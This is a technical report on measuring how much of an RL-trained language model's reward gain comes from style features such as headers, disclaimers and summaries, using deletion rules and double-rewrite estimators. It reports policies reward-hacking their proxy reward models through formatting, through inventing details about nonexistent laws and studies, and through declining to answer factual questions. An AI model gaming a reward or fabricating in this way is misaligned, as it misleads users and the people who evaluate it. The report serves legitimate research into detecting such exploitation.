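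Bold marks belong almost entirely to the attribute-only part. List numbers are less clear-cut, because they indicate that the order matters and a later sentence may refer back to "step 2". Deleting a disclaimer such as "Never mix vinegar with bleach" also deletes a claim about the world, so the disclaimer can't be separated from the content. For such a feature, no text corresponds to r(c₁, 0), because any change in m also changes c.

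More accurate editing rules don't solve this. In the rent-seeking paper, Wang and colleagues found that 87% of the sentences their disclaimer rule removed were disclaimers, but even a rule with 100% precision would remove warnings that some readers need.

If deleting a feature also deletes information, the loss of information looks like an effect of style. One way to detect this is to compare the drop in score with the drop from deleting an ordinary sentence. The forecasting paper measures the second drop by deleting one random sentence that contains none of the features. If removing a disclaimer lowers the score no more than removing another sentence of the same length, the test is no evidence that the reward model favors disclaimers over ordinary content. Another check is to ask a reader of the edited answer to list each step in order. If any information is missing, the drop in score is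 still a causal effect, but it is the effect of deleting a warning or a sequence rather than of removing a cautious or orderly style.

### Edited texts that nobody would write

Standard mediation analysis requires overlap, meaning that among cases with the same background characteristics, every level of the mediator must have some chance of occurring both with and without the treatment. If the trained policy never answers a how-to question without headers, its outputs contain no evidence about how such an answer would score. Overlap fails for text if the analyst holds all the wording fixed, because the wording of an email completely determines whether it is polite. Gui and Veitch call this violation "apparent" because the analyst doesn't have to hold all the wording fixed. Their method discards the information that only predicts the attribute and adjusts for the rest, so overlap has to hold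 only among texts that match in the remaining respects. They also assume that readers perceive the attribute the writer intended.

An editor can create the missing text and a reward model can score any text, so overlap is irrelevant if the question is only how this reward model scores this edited text. Overlap matters when a researcher uses that score to estimate the score a plain answer would get. Reward models learn from responses that people or policies wrote, and a stripped response may be unlike all of them. In the forecasting experiments, the parent policies' responses averaged 16.5 headers and bold spans. The editing rules keep the words, so each former header becomes a few unformatted words on their own line.

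There is some evidence that unusual text affects scores. In the rent-seeking paper, Wang and colleagues found that each of their proxy reward models overrated responses that had a high probability under its base model (the language model it was built from). An edit that makes a text less probable could therefore lower its score even if the reward model didn't reward headers. The forecasting paper's results are consistent with this concern. The gold reward fell by 0.313 standard deviations when Wang and colleagues deleted headers and bold type, but by only 0.216 when they also deleted list markers. The more heavily edited text scored higher, perhaps because bullet points without their headings read more oddly than plain paragraphs.

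Researchers can check whether the edited answers read oddly by comparing the base model's probabilities for the original answers, the edited answers and answers that were plain from the start. This comparison is possible for formatting because the formatting rule in the rent-seeking paper changed 66.6% of 46,500 outputs and left the rest unchanged. If the edited answers are far less probable than the naturally plain ones, part of the fall in score may come from their oddness.

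### A policy has no single header count for a prompt

A natural effect depends on how many headers the starting policy would have used, and that number varies between responses to the same prompt. Running both policies on the same prompt doesn't determine which of the starting policy's responses should be paired with which of the trained policy's.

The reward formula from the previous section, r = c + 0.1m + 0.05cm, shows why this matters. On one prompt, suppose that the trained policy always uses six headers but writes a good answer (c = 2) half the time and a weak one (c = 0) otherwise. The starting policy always has c = 0 and uses no headers or four, with equal probability. The gain is again 1.7 points. The total indirect effect depends on how the starting policy's header counts line up with the trained policy's answers:

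| Pairing | Mean score of edited answers | Total indirect effect | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four headers on good answers, none on weak ones | 1.4 | 0.5 | 29% |
| Random | 1.3 | 0.6 | 35% |
| None on good answers, four on weak ones | 1.2 | 0.7 | 41% |

Samples from the two policies cannot show which row is right, however many we draw. Assuming cross-world independence amounts to assuming the random pairing. Feeding both policies the same random numbers would produce a definite pairing, but that pairing would depend on how the random numbers are turned into words.

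The definition of an interventional effect includes the random pairing. The researcher draws a header count from the starting policy's samples for the prompt and imposes it on one of the trained policy's answers, regardless of which answer it is. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* explains that interventional effects set only the distribution of mediator values, while natural effects give each case its own value. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2012), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, also avoid counterfactuals by treating the mediator as a second treatment. For text, this means choosing a policy and then setting the headers by a rule.

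With random pairing, the direct effect is an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by how often the starting policy uses each header count. In the example, the controlled direct effect is 1.0 at zero headers and 1.2 at four. Their weighted average is 1.1, which equals the gain of 1.7 minus the indirect effect of 0.6.

The interventional effects measure something slightly different from the natural ones. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* gives the usual formula for the indirect effect, which in this report's notation is E[r(c₁, G₁)] − E[r(c₁, G₀)]. Here G₁ and G₀ are random draws from the trained and the starting policy's header counts for the prompt, so even the trained policy's own headers are reshuffled among its answers. Suppose the trained policy instead put twelve headers on its good answers and none on its weak ones. Its actual mean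 score would be 2.2, but the reshuffled answers would average 1.9. The 0.3-point difference comes from putting headers where they raise the score most, and neither the interventional direct effect nor the indirect effect includes it.

Random draws also do not repair a faulty edit. Similarly, *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?*, a study of Korean households, uses interventional effects because they remain well defined when there are unmeasured variables, but cautions that these effects do not adjust for those variables.

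### Many prompts, few training runs

A removal test on 500 prompts can support a precise statement about two particular policies. For a statement about what training does in general, the sample size is the number of training runs, because runs that differ only in random seed can produce noticeably different policies. In the rent-seeking experiments, three policies trained with the same set-up but different seeds wrote answers of different lengths to the same prompts.

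If R runs each use N fresh prompts, the variance of the average effect is

(variance between runs) / R + (variance between prompts) / (R × N)

Suppose the points earned through headers have a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs and 1 between prompts. With one run and 500 prompts, a standard error calculated from the prompts alone is 0.045, but the standard error for training in general, which also counts the variation between runs, is about 0.16. With 5,000 prompts it would still be about 0.15. A researcher with a single run can't estimate the variation between runs, because that takes at least two.

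Wang and colleagues used three seeds for each of the four main pairings of policy and reward model, and calculated their intervals by resampling both prompts and seeds. Their runs with stronger penalties for drifting from the starting policy had one seed each. Even three seeds is a small sample. A conventional 95% interval for the mean of three runs extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, compared with about two for a large sample.

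In the forecasting paper, Wang and colleagues changed how much a reward model rewarded headers, and the measured change in that reward differed by at most 0.04 standard deviations among the six parent policies. The effects of training varied more. For the early change in gold reward, the rank correlation between forecast and result ranged from 0.43 to 0.89. If the reward for a feature is measured on one policy, it may therefore be a good estimate for other runs of the same recipe, even if the effects of training differ.

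Training more policy seeds against one reward model doesn't show how results vary between reward models. For the rent-seeking paper, Wang and colleagues trained several proxies from each model family, but their main reinforcement learning runs used only one Qwen proxy and one Llama proxy, which they chose for their nearly equal accuracy. Three policies trained against the same proxy are all exposed to that proxy's errors. A claim about reward models of that kind would need several such models, each with its own training runs.

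## How can a feature be removed without changing anything else?

More training runs reduce the uncertainty about training's general effect, but not the error from a faulty edit. That error depends on whether the editor is a fixed rule or a language model. Rules change very little of the text but work only on features that a program can locate. Language models can change tone, complexity or sentiment, but they usually change something else too.

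### Deletion by rule

A deletion rule defines a pattern to look for and what to cut. In the forecasting experiments, Wang and colleagues count any bullet or number at the start of a line as a list marker, and any final paragraph that opens with a summary phrase as a closing summary. One of their example responses has four bold phrases, including the label "Explanation:". The rule for bold type removes the formatting but keeps the words, so the label stays as plain text with its colon and the response still looks divided into labelled parts.

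The same rule always makes the same edit, so anyone can compare the two versions character by character. A rule makes mistakes when its pattern matches the wrong text. For the rent-seeking paper, Wang and colleagues read 110 edited responses and tightened five of their rules before they calculated any effect on rent. The order matters because a researcher who already knows the scores can try several patterns and pick the one with the largest drop in score. They later checked 10,907 deletions of closing summaries, and none had removed the line with the answer. They also tried a rule for text addressed to the grader, but all 20 of the matches they read were legitimate content, and the rule isn't among the eight they used.

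### What language models change besides the feature

Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to adjust the sentiment of a response and change nothing else, but it also corrected typos nearly every time. When a response was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered the question instead of rewriting it. One response asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". The positive version began with "Certainly!" and explained what the company does. The score from ArmoRM, a public reward model, rose from 0.077 to 0.108, and at least part of that rise probably came from the explanation.

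Other responses have no sentiment to reverse. When GPT-4o was asked for a negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues checked for such cases manually and kept only datasets where the feature made sense for every example.

A model can change other features of a text even when told to preserve them. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a model rewrote 15,705 pieces of advice in a different register, with instructions to keep the verdict, the stance and the depth. The median length rose from 51 to 116 words. Only 36.5% of the rewrites kept the persona of the original, and 38% of the stoic responses turned into consoling ones. A change in score after such an edit could come from the register, the stance or the added length.

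Rewriting can also raise scores whether it strengthens or weakens the feature. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two language models rewrote 120 machine-learning papers in opposite directions on six aspects of rhetoric, and five language models reviewed the results. Making a paper's contributions more prominent raised its mean overall score by 0.19 points, and making them less prominent raised it by 0.05. More formal technical language added 0.14 points, and plainer language added 0.03. Presumably all four edits polished the prose, so the difference between the two directions, about 0.14 points for prominence, estimates the effect of prominence better than either change alone.

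### Rewriting twice

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, is a method for getting a usable estimate from a rewriter that makes such errors. It treats a feature as either present or absent. For a response that has the feature, it works like this:

1. A language model rewrites the response without the feature.
2. The model rewrites the new text to put the feature back. The result is a rewrite of the rewrite, or return rewrite for short.
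3. The reward model scores the rewrite and the return rewrite.
4. The estimated effect of the feature is the return rewrite's score minus the rewrite's score.

If a response lacks the feature, the language model adds it and then removes it again. The estimated effect is the first rewrite's score minus the second's. The original response's score isn't used, whether or not it has the feature. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o.

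The more obvious estimate needs only one rewrite and compares it with the original. Let ε be the score of the rewrite minus the score of an ideal edit that changes the feature and nothing else. The single-rewrite estimate is then

- for a response that has the feature: score of original − score of rewrite = true effect − ε
- for a response that lacks it: score of rewrite − score of original = true effect + ε

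Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for a friendly tone and subtracts 0.3 for typos. Both original responses below contain typos, which the rewriter always fixes.

| Text | Tone | Typos | Score (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly original | friendly | yes | 2.0 |
| Its rewrite | neutral | no | 1.8 |
| Its return rewrite | friendly | no | 2.3 |
| Neutral original | neutral | yes | 1.5 |
| Its rewrite | friendly | no | 2.3 |
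| Its return rewrite | neutral | no | 1.8 |

For the friendly original, the single-rewrite estimate is 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2, which is 0.3 too low. For the neutral original, it is 2.3 − 1.5 = 0.8, which is 0.3 too high. The double-rewrite estimate is 2.3 − 1.8 = 0.5 for both originals, because neither of the compared texts has typos.

Reber and colleagues define the average effect of a feature over the responses that have it, over those that lack it, and over all responses. They see no reason to expect these three averages to be equal, even with perfect edits, since a friendly tone may raise the score more for the kind of answer that tends to be friendly. A removal test needs the average over responses that have the feature. Multiplying that average by the share of a policy's outputs that have the feature gives the mean fall in score over all its outputs.

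The error from a single rewrite also depends on which responses are averaged. If half of the responses are friendly, the two errors in the example cancel, and the overall average is (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.5, which is correct. If 80% are friendly, the overall average is 0.32. A removal test uses only friendly responses, so its estimate is off by the full 0.3.

### The two assumptions

Two assumptions are sufficient for the double rewrite to give the right answer on average. To state them, we split the remainder c into a part z that the rewriter never alters, such as the topic, and a part e that it may alter, such as the spelling.

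- The off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whether the model adds or removes the feature, the new e comes from the same distribution.
- The off-target changes add to the reward without interacting with anything else, so that r = g(z, m) + h(e) for some functions g and h. Both functions may also depend on the prompt.

With the feature present (m = 1) in one text and absent (m = 0) in the other, the expected difference between them is

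[g(z, 1) + E h(e)] − [g(z, 0) + E h(e)] = g(z, 1) − g(z, 0)

The right-hand side is the true effect, because h(e) would be the same in the original and in an ideal edit of it. Theorem 4.1 of the paper states the result for all three averages. The estimates are unbiased, and their errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n for n responses, if the reward is bounded, both assumptions hold, and the responses are independent draws from a population in which some have the feature and some lack it. Reber and colleagues claim only that the theorem shows imperfect rewrites can give a correct causal estimate in some circumstances, and that its conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

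The notation also relies on the return rewrite restoring the feature to its original level. This is harmless for a feature that is either present or absent. But if a rewriter deletes six headers and later puts back two, headers are present again, and the estimate measures the value of two headers instead of six.

### When the errors do not cancel

Suppose the rewriter in the example fixes typos when it makes a text neutral but leaves them when it makes a text friendly. The estimate from the friendly original is still correct, because its neutral rewrite has no typos and the return rewrite doesn't put them back, so the difference is 2.3 − 1.8 = 0.5. The neutral original keeps its typos when it becomes friendly (2.0) and loses them when it becomes neutral again (1.8), so its estimate is 0.2. This failure of the assumption biases the average over responses that lack the feature but not the average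 over those that have it.

Off-target changes that the return rewrite reverses are worse, because they distort both estimates. If the rewriter adds a tip worth 0.2 points whenever it makes a text friendlier, and cuts the tip whenever it makes a text neutral, both estimates are 0.7 instead of 0.5.

This seems to have happened in one of Reber and colleagues' examples. The original response lists what a degree in criminal justice enables someone to do. To make it negative, GPT-4o changed "able" to "unable", which reversed the claim as well as the sentiment. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The return rewrite made the claim positive again and scored 0.109. The double-rewrite estimate is the difference between the two rewrites' scores, 0.070. This is the largest estimate among the ten sentiment examples in the same table, which have a median of about 0.013. Much of it probably comes from the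 statement becoming false or unhelpful.

Reber and colleagues check for off-target changes by rewriting each response twice, once to change the feature and once to change it back, and comparing the scores of the originals with those of the second rewrites. If the rewriter changed only the feature, the two distributions would match. On responses from a public dialogue dataset they differed, which proves that the rewriter made off-target changes. A match would prove little, however. In the criminal-justice example, the answer's score returned to within 0.003 of its original value even though the first rewrite had changed the answer's meaning.

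Removing a feature that needs extra words is especially likely to change something else. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the RATE procedure to build pairs of responses that differ in length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. Their example of added length expands a short sentence about the benefits of exercise to mention jogging and cycling, 30 minutes a day and lower cortisol. A rewriter that shortens the text again would cut most of these details, so any reward due to the details would be counted as an effect of length.

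The additivity assumption can fail too. Suppose typos lower the reward by 0.3 points in a neutral text but only 0.1 in a friendly one, where looser writing is normal. Friendliness then adds 0.7 points in the originals, which have typos, but RATE still gives 0.5 because it compares two clean texts. The 0.5 is a real effect, but only in text that GPT-4o has tidied up. Exact additivity is unlikely, since, as we saw, the reward for list markers depends on the rest of the text or on how many markers there are.

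### How well RATE works in tests

Testing an estimator requires a case where the true effect is known. Reber and colleagues built one from film reviews, using a feature that a reward model should ignore, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, and varied how many words they misspelled. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6, and so did its rewrite of that version back to a vowel start. The single-rewrite estimate for that review is therefore −2.0 points, and the double-rewrite estimate is zero. Across the dataset, the difference in mean scores and the single-rewrite estimate both moved further from zero as the typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

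In another experiment, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and estimated the effect of length, which should be close to zero. They resampled about 9,000 reviews so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose in steps from 50% to 100%, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell to zero. The difference in means closely followed this correlation. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate became slightly more negative as the correlation grew.

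Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's rewards using 5,148 rated assistant responses. The true effect was unknown and probably positive, but it should not have changed when they made helpful responses in the sample more complex on average. As the correlation between helpfulness and complexity increased, the difference in means rose, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant and varied less than the single-rewrite estimate.

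These results are good evidence that rewriting twice removes errors like typo correction, which GPT-4o makes in both directions and never undoes. They are weaker evidence about errors that depend on the direction of the rewrite. The vowel experiment was unlikely to produce such errors, because changing the first word of a review seldom requires changing what the review claims.

On several leading reward models, the difference in means gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. One of these models, from NCSOFT, was meant to correct biases in an earlier reward model, FsfairX, including a bias towards length. By RATE's estimate, it had improved less on length than the difference in means suggests, and it may have started to penalize complexity.

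### Adding the behaviour as well as removing it

RATE needs a researcher to name the feature in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a language model to propose features. The language model reads two responses to the same prompt and suggests behaviours that might explain why the reward model scored one higher, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity". Another model then tests each suggestion by adding the behaviour to the lower-scored response, which should raise the score, and removing it from the higher-scored response, which should lower the score.

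To limit unintended changes, the procedure first locates short phrases in each response that show the behaviour, and the editing model works outwards from them. When adding a behaviour, the model is instructed not to fix mistakes or add new facts. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-5-mini rated removals made this way at 9.32 on average, against 7.97 for removals made without the located phrases. GPT-5-mini had also done the editing, but a different model ranked the two methods similarly (9.19 against 8.43).

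He and colleagues evaluated the proposals on 300 new pairs of responses for each of three reward models. Both edits moved the score in the expected direction for 35% to 38% of the behaviours that GPT-4o proposed. They then trained their own explainers to prefer proposals that had passed both tests, and the best of these reached 48%. The published success rates for that reward model, FsfairX, allow a fuller breakdown:

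| Result of the two edits | GPT-4o's proposals | Best trained explainer's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeeded | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Only adding succeeded | 10.1% | 16.9% |
| Only removing succeeded | 7.9% | 10.1% |
| Neither succeeded | 46.4% | 24.6% |

Training nearly halved the share of proposals that failed both tests. But the share on which the tests disagreed rose from 18% to 27%.

An edit counts as successful if the score moves in the right direction by any amount, so some disagreements are just noise around zero. Others could reflect real differences between the two responses. For example, bullet points may help a thorough answer but not a one-line one, in which case removing them from the first succeeds and adding them to the second fails. The reverse happens when the higher-scored response has a substitute for the behaviour. If it also has numbered headings, removing the bullets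 may not lower its score. RATE's separate averages for responses with and without a feature would differ for the same reasons.

The third possibility is that the edit in one direction is faulty. In one of the printed examples, the prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" and the proposed behaviour is answering directly before giving context. The lower-scored response is muddled and says that cattle have wings or the ability to fly. The editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the front, and the score rose by 2.7 points. In the higher-scored response, the editor moved the same verdict from the first sentence to the end of a later one, and the score fell by 1.3. The removal only moved the answer, while the addition also supplied a correct answer that the original lacked. Both edits passed, but the 2.7-point rise is probably not due to directness alone.

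Putting the removed behaviour back into the edited response helps to separate these explanations. If the score returns to its old level, the editor probably did little lasting damage, and the disagreement more likely comes from the difference between the two responses. This check would still miss a reversed claim, as in the criminal-justice example.

Agreement between the two edits is weaker evidence than it looks. A response may outscore its rival partly because of accidental wording that raises its reward-model score. Almost any edit could disturb that wording and lower the score, and for the same reason almost any edit to the lower-scored response could raise its score. Li and colleagues saw this pattern with their AI reviewers: after rewriting, papers with low initial scores tended to rise and those with high scores tended to fall. Some of that change must come from random variation between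 reviews, which a reward model doesn't have. He and colleagues also made random edits, to compare editing quality. The share of random edits that pass both tests would be the right baseline for the 35% and the 48%.

### Checking the edits

Before interpreting a change in score, a researcher should confirm that the edit removed the feature. For markup, they can rerun the detector on the edited text. For tone or sentiment, they need a judge, preferably a different model from the one that did the editing. If the feature remains in a fifth of the responses, and these are otherwise typical, the measured drop in score is a fifth too small.

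It is harder to check that the content survived, but programs can catch many failures. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) measured how panels of AI judges react to formatting, wordiness and the order of two candidates. They used fixed transformations where possible and rewrites by a small language model elsewhere. When they asked the model to make a text more concise, for example, they told it to keep the claims, the sentiment and the numbers. They kept only the pairs that passed automatic checks of the content. Li and colleagues compared citations, labels, links, file paths and code in each rewritten paper with the original, sent violations back to the rewriting model, and discarded papers that it couldn't fix. Such checks would not have caught "unable" in place of "able", so someone still has to read a sample.

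Discarding failed edits limits the result to responses that the editor could handle. If the editor fails mostly on long answers with many headers, the remaining sample understates how much the policy relies on headers. Reporting how many responses were discarded, and how their original scores compare with the rest, lets readers judge how serious this problem is.

A placebo edit puts a response through the same process without changing the feature. With a language model, the researcher can ask for a rewrite that keeps the friendly tone. In the earlier example, this placebo would fix the typos and raise the friendly original's score from 2.0 to 2.3, an off-target effect of 0.3. Subtracting the neutral rewrite's score from the placebo's gives 2.3 − 1.8 = 0.5, the same answer as RATE. Both texts are only one rewrite away from the original. The comparison still fails if the rewriter makes different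 errors when keeping the tone than when changing it.

For a rule that deletes whole sentences, the natural placebo is to delete an ordinary sentence of similar length. Wang and colleagues deleted random sentences, and their results show why the placebo needs repeating for each reward model. They had retrained their reward models to change how formatting and two other features affect the score, not how ordinary content does. Yet in the most extreme case, retraining increased the drop in score from deleting a random sentence by 0.45 standard deviations.

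Placebo results also help in judging which effects are large enough to take seriously. Wang and colleagues checked their retrained reward models by measuring how much the reward for untargeted features had changed, which was typically 0.07 standard deviations. They accepted an intended change only if it had the right sign and was at least three times as large. On responses from the policies they were about to train, 15 of the 16 intended changes in the reward for headers and list markers passed. The other was a fall of 0.20 in the reward for list markers, just short of the 0.213 threshold.

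## How much of a trained model's gain have removal tests traced to style?

The most detailed removal test on trained policies is in the rent-seeking paper by Wang and colleagues. They applied eight deletion rules to the outputs of 12 trained policies and measured how much of the unsupported reward gain, meaning the gain not backed by better quality, disappeared. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unsupported gain when the policy and the reward model both came from the Qwen family, and for 8% or less in the other three pairings of policy and reward model. After all eight deletions, at least 70% of the unsupported gain remained.

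### The four pairings

Wang and colleagues made the starting policies by fine-tuning two small open models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, on 100,000 conversations each. They built the proxy reward models from the same two base models and trained each policy against each proxy, with three random seeds per pairing. Each run lasted 600 steps, and in each step the policy wrote eight responses to each of 64 prompts.

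When trained on 20,000 preference pairs, the Qwen reward model was right on 86.6% of unseen pairs and the Llama one on 79.7%. Comparing these two would have mixed up their accuracy with their particular biases, so the researchers trained the Qwen proxy used for reinforcement learning on only 3,000 pairs. It and the Llama proxy were then equally accurate, at 79.8%, but the Qwen proxy had seen about a seventh as much data. If the two score formatting differently, the reason could be the Qwen proxy's shorter training rather than anything about Qwen.

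### Rent and the capture index

All rewards in the study are on a common scale, in standard deviations of the scores for the starting policies' responses. The rent of a single response (its proxy reward minus its gold reward) depends on where the scale puts its zero, so the useful quantity is excess rent, the rise in mean rent since the start of training. Wang and colleagues also define a capture index:

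capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

The index is 0 if gold reward rose as much as proxy reward, 1 if gold reward stayed the same, and above 1 if gold reward fell. Multiplying the index by the proxy gain gives the excess rent.

For the Qwen policy and Qwen proxy, the published average gold reward rose from about 0.5 before training to about 1.7 after it. The final capture index was 0.41, which implies a proxy gain of about 2.0, including about 0.8 of excess rent. Little of this rent appeared early. In one of the three runs, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600.

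The amount of rent to explain depends on the quality of the proxy. When the researchers picked the best of 64 responses instead of training the policy, the capture index averaged 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs and 0.17 for proxies trained on 80,000. Developers of commercial assistants presumably use much better reward models than these, so the same amount of optimization should produce less rent.

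### Choosing what to delete

A removal test can't detect the effect of a feature that nobody thought to remove. To find candidates, Wang and colleagues collected 228 pairs of responses to the same prompt with nearly the same gold reward (within 0.15 standard deviations) but very different proxy rewards. Since the two responses are about equally good by the gold reward, their other differences may explain the extra proxy reward. In 108 pairs, both responses came from the 256 samples that a starting policy generated for best-of-n selection. The other 120 paired a policy's first and last answers to a prompt during reinforcement learning.

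A judge model, Gemma 4, listed what each response had that the other lacked, without saying which was better. Grouping the resulting 2,369 short descriptions by similarity gave 25 categories. An earlier attempt, which did not match the responses on gold reward, gave categories that mostly described differences in quality.

Five categories appeared mainly in the responses with higher rent: structured formatting, bulleted key points, closing summaries, lists of external resources and disclaimers. The pattern was strongest for closing summaries, where 91% of the descriptions in the category referred to the higher-rent response. Yet deleting the summaries raised rent in most pairings, because it lowered the gold reward more than the proxy reward. Responses with summaries probably also differ from the others in other ways, such as length. Comparing pairs can therefore suggest features to test,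 but measuring their effect still requires deleting them.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use a search that doesn't need a trained policy. A language model reads sampled responses with their scores and proposes features that might raise the score. Another model rewrites responses to add or remove each feature. The search favours features that raise the reward but make a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, less likely to prefer the response. The first model then proposes variations on these features, and the cycle repeats.

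One line of proposals began with spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward, then moved on to repeated words and extra spaces, and ended with triple spaces between words. Triple spaces raised the reward by 0.41 points, although the judge preferred the normally spaced version about 97% of the time. The search produced 17 final candidates from 7 of the 20 prompt topics, and 10 of the 17 held up on new prompts.

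Few people would have thought of testing triple spaces, so the search can find features that a manual list would miss. But when the researchers planted known biases in a reward model, the language model was less likely to propose the right feature if almost all or almost none of the sampled responses had it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also warn that a policy may never learn a bias found this way, because it may never write text with that feature. Triple spaces may be an example. Comparing a policy's answers from the start and end of training avoids this problem, because any consistent difference between them is something the policy has learned.

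### What the deletions removed

The eight rules delete formatting, closing summaries, repeated sentences, lists of resources, disclaimers, stock phrases, restatements of the prompt and the model's remarks about its own answer. Wang and colleagues read 181 edited responses to check the rules. The formatting rule changed two thirds of the outputs and the summary rule almost a quarter. The other six each changed 8% or less, so they were unlikely to move the average much.

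For each rule, the rent share is the mean fall in rent after the deletion, divided by excess rent. These are the results at step 600:

| Policy | Proxy | Capture index | Rent share of formatting | Rent share of all eight rules | Rent removed by all rules, as a share of the proxy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 35% | 30% | 12% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 8% | 12% | 7% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | at most 4% | 6% | 3% |
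| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | at most 4% | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the capture index multiplied by the rent share of all eight rules. In the top row, the formatting rule alone removes more rent than all the rules together because deleting some features, such as summaries, raises rent.

The 95% interval for the 35% figure is 32% to 38%, so the result is precise for these runs. With the Llama proxy, lists of external resources had a rent share of about 5% in each pairing, more than formatting had. The results only partly support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that policies learn whatever their particular reward model overrates. With the same Qwen proxy, the rent share of formatting was 35% for the Qwen policy and 8% for the Llama policy. The policy must therefore matter too, perhaps because the two policies formatted their answers differently from the start.

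With a Qwen policy and Qwen proxy, the rent share of formatting was −20% at step 100. The formatting raised the gold reward more than the proxy reward, so deleting it increased rent. By step 600, deleting formatting reduced rent. Growth in excess rent can't explain this reversal, because dividing by a larger positive number doesn't change the sign. The formatting or the surrounding text must have changed.

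Best-of-n selection produced no formatting rent. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy learns to exploit formatting during reinforcement learning, since selection can only pick from what the starting policy already writes. But selection also changes the outputs much less, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies assign to the same texts. Picking the best of 256 responses produces a divergence of at most 4.5 nats (the unit of divergence), while the trained Qwen policies ended at 112 and 119 nats. At 4 nats, the capture index for the Qwen policy and Qwen proxy was 0.14 with reinforcement learning and 0.24 with selection. Formatting rent could therefore result from moving much further from the starting policy, whichever method is used. Comparing the two methods at the same high divergence would test this, but best-of-n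 selection can't get close to 100 nats because its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

### Formatting's share of the reward gain

The 35% is a share of excess rent, not of the reward gain. Its numerator is definition (a) applied to rent in the final outputs, and its denominator is a change since the start of training (see the second section).

The portion eliminated, definition (b), would also subtract the reward that formatting added to the starting policy's outputs. That amount is probably close to zero or negative, because formatting added no reward to the best-of-n responses, which came from the starting policy, and its share of the gain was negative early in training. If so, definition (b) would give at least 35%.

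Scores from the forecasting paper give a rough estimate of how much of the reward gain itself came from formatting. Wang and colleagues used the same three Qwen policies and three more from the same recipe, after 50 further steps of training. About 97% of the responses they sampled contained both list markers and headers or bold type. Deleting all formatting from these responses lowered the proxy reward by 0.485 standard deviations. The proxy gain in this pairing was about 2.0, so the drop was roughly a quarter of the gain.

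By definition (b), formatting's share of the reward gain could be smaller, because the starting policy also used some formatting and the proxy probably rewarded it. Nobody has published how much the proxy reward drops when formatting is removed from the starting policy's outputs, so we can't tell how much smaller.

The same deletion lowered the gold reward by 0.216, so rent fell by 0.269. This is close to the 0.28 from the rent-seeking paper (35% of an excess rent of about 0.8). The two figures come from overlapping sets of policies, so their agreement is mainly evidence that the measurement is repeatable.

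The result also depends heavily on what counts as formatting. In the forecasting paper, rent rose by 0.139 when Wang and colleagues deleted only headers and bold type. If they had used this definition in the rent-seeking paper, they would probably have concluded that formatting reduces rent in the pairing where it now appears to be the largest source.

Rent also excludes any credit for formatting that the proxy and the gold reward share. One of the two gold reward models is a Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B, apparently the same one that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy searched for biases. As a check on their method, they tested seven kinds of formatting on a broad mixture of prompts, and this model favoured only bold type. On requests for how-to guides, it also favoured lists. If part of this preference is unjustified, the proxy could have learned that part from the gold reward's labels, and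 rent would not include it.

### What the rules leave unexplained

The eight rules leave between 70% and 94% of excess rent unexplained. Longer answers are associated with some of the remainder, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the rules and length together account for up to half of the excess rent. To explain the rest, they tested behaviours that no rule can delete because they consist of the claims an answer makes.

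They asked each policy about 300 invented studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies. One question was about the provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest answer would say that the model can't verify that such a law exists. They also asked 300 ordinary factual questions. A judge model classified the answers:

| Policy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
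|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama, before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen, trained against Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama, trained against Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen, trained against Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, trained against Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Policies trained against the Qwen proxy answered nearly everything and almost always made up details. Policies trained against the Llama proxy usually explained how to look the answer up instead of giving it. The Llama policy answered 35% of the factual questions correctly before training and 2% afterwards.

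The proxies' scores explain much of this. On the starting policies' answers, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than an admission of uncertainty, while the gold reward scored them 0.80 to 1.12 lower. On the starting Qwen policy's answers, the Llama proxy scored the two no differently.

The Llama policy is harder to explain. On the policy's starting answers, the Llama proxy scored invented details 0.56 higher than admitted uncertainty, but training reduced the share of answers with invented details from 95% to 30%. Only about 15 of the 300 starting answers contained no invented details, so the 0.56 comes from a very small comparison group. The Llama proxy may also have scored instructions for looking things up higher than either alternative.

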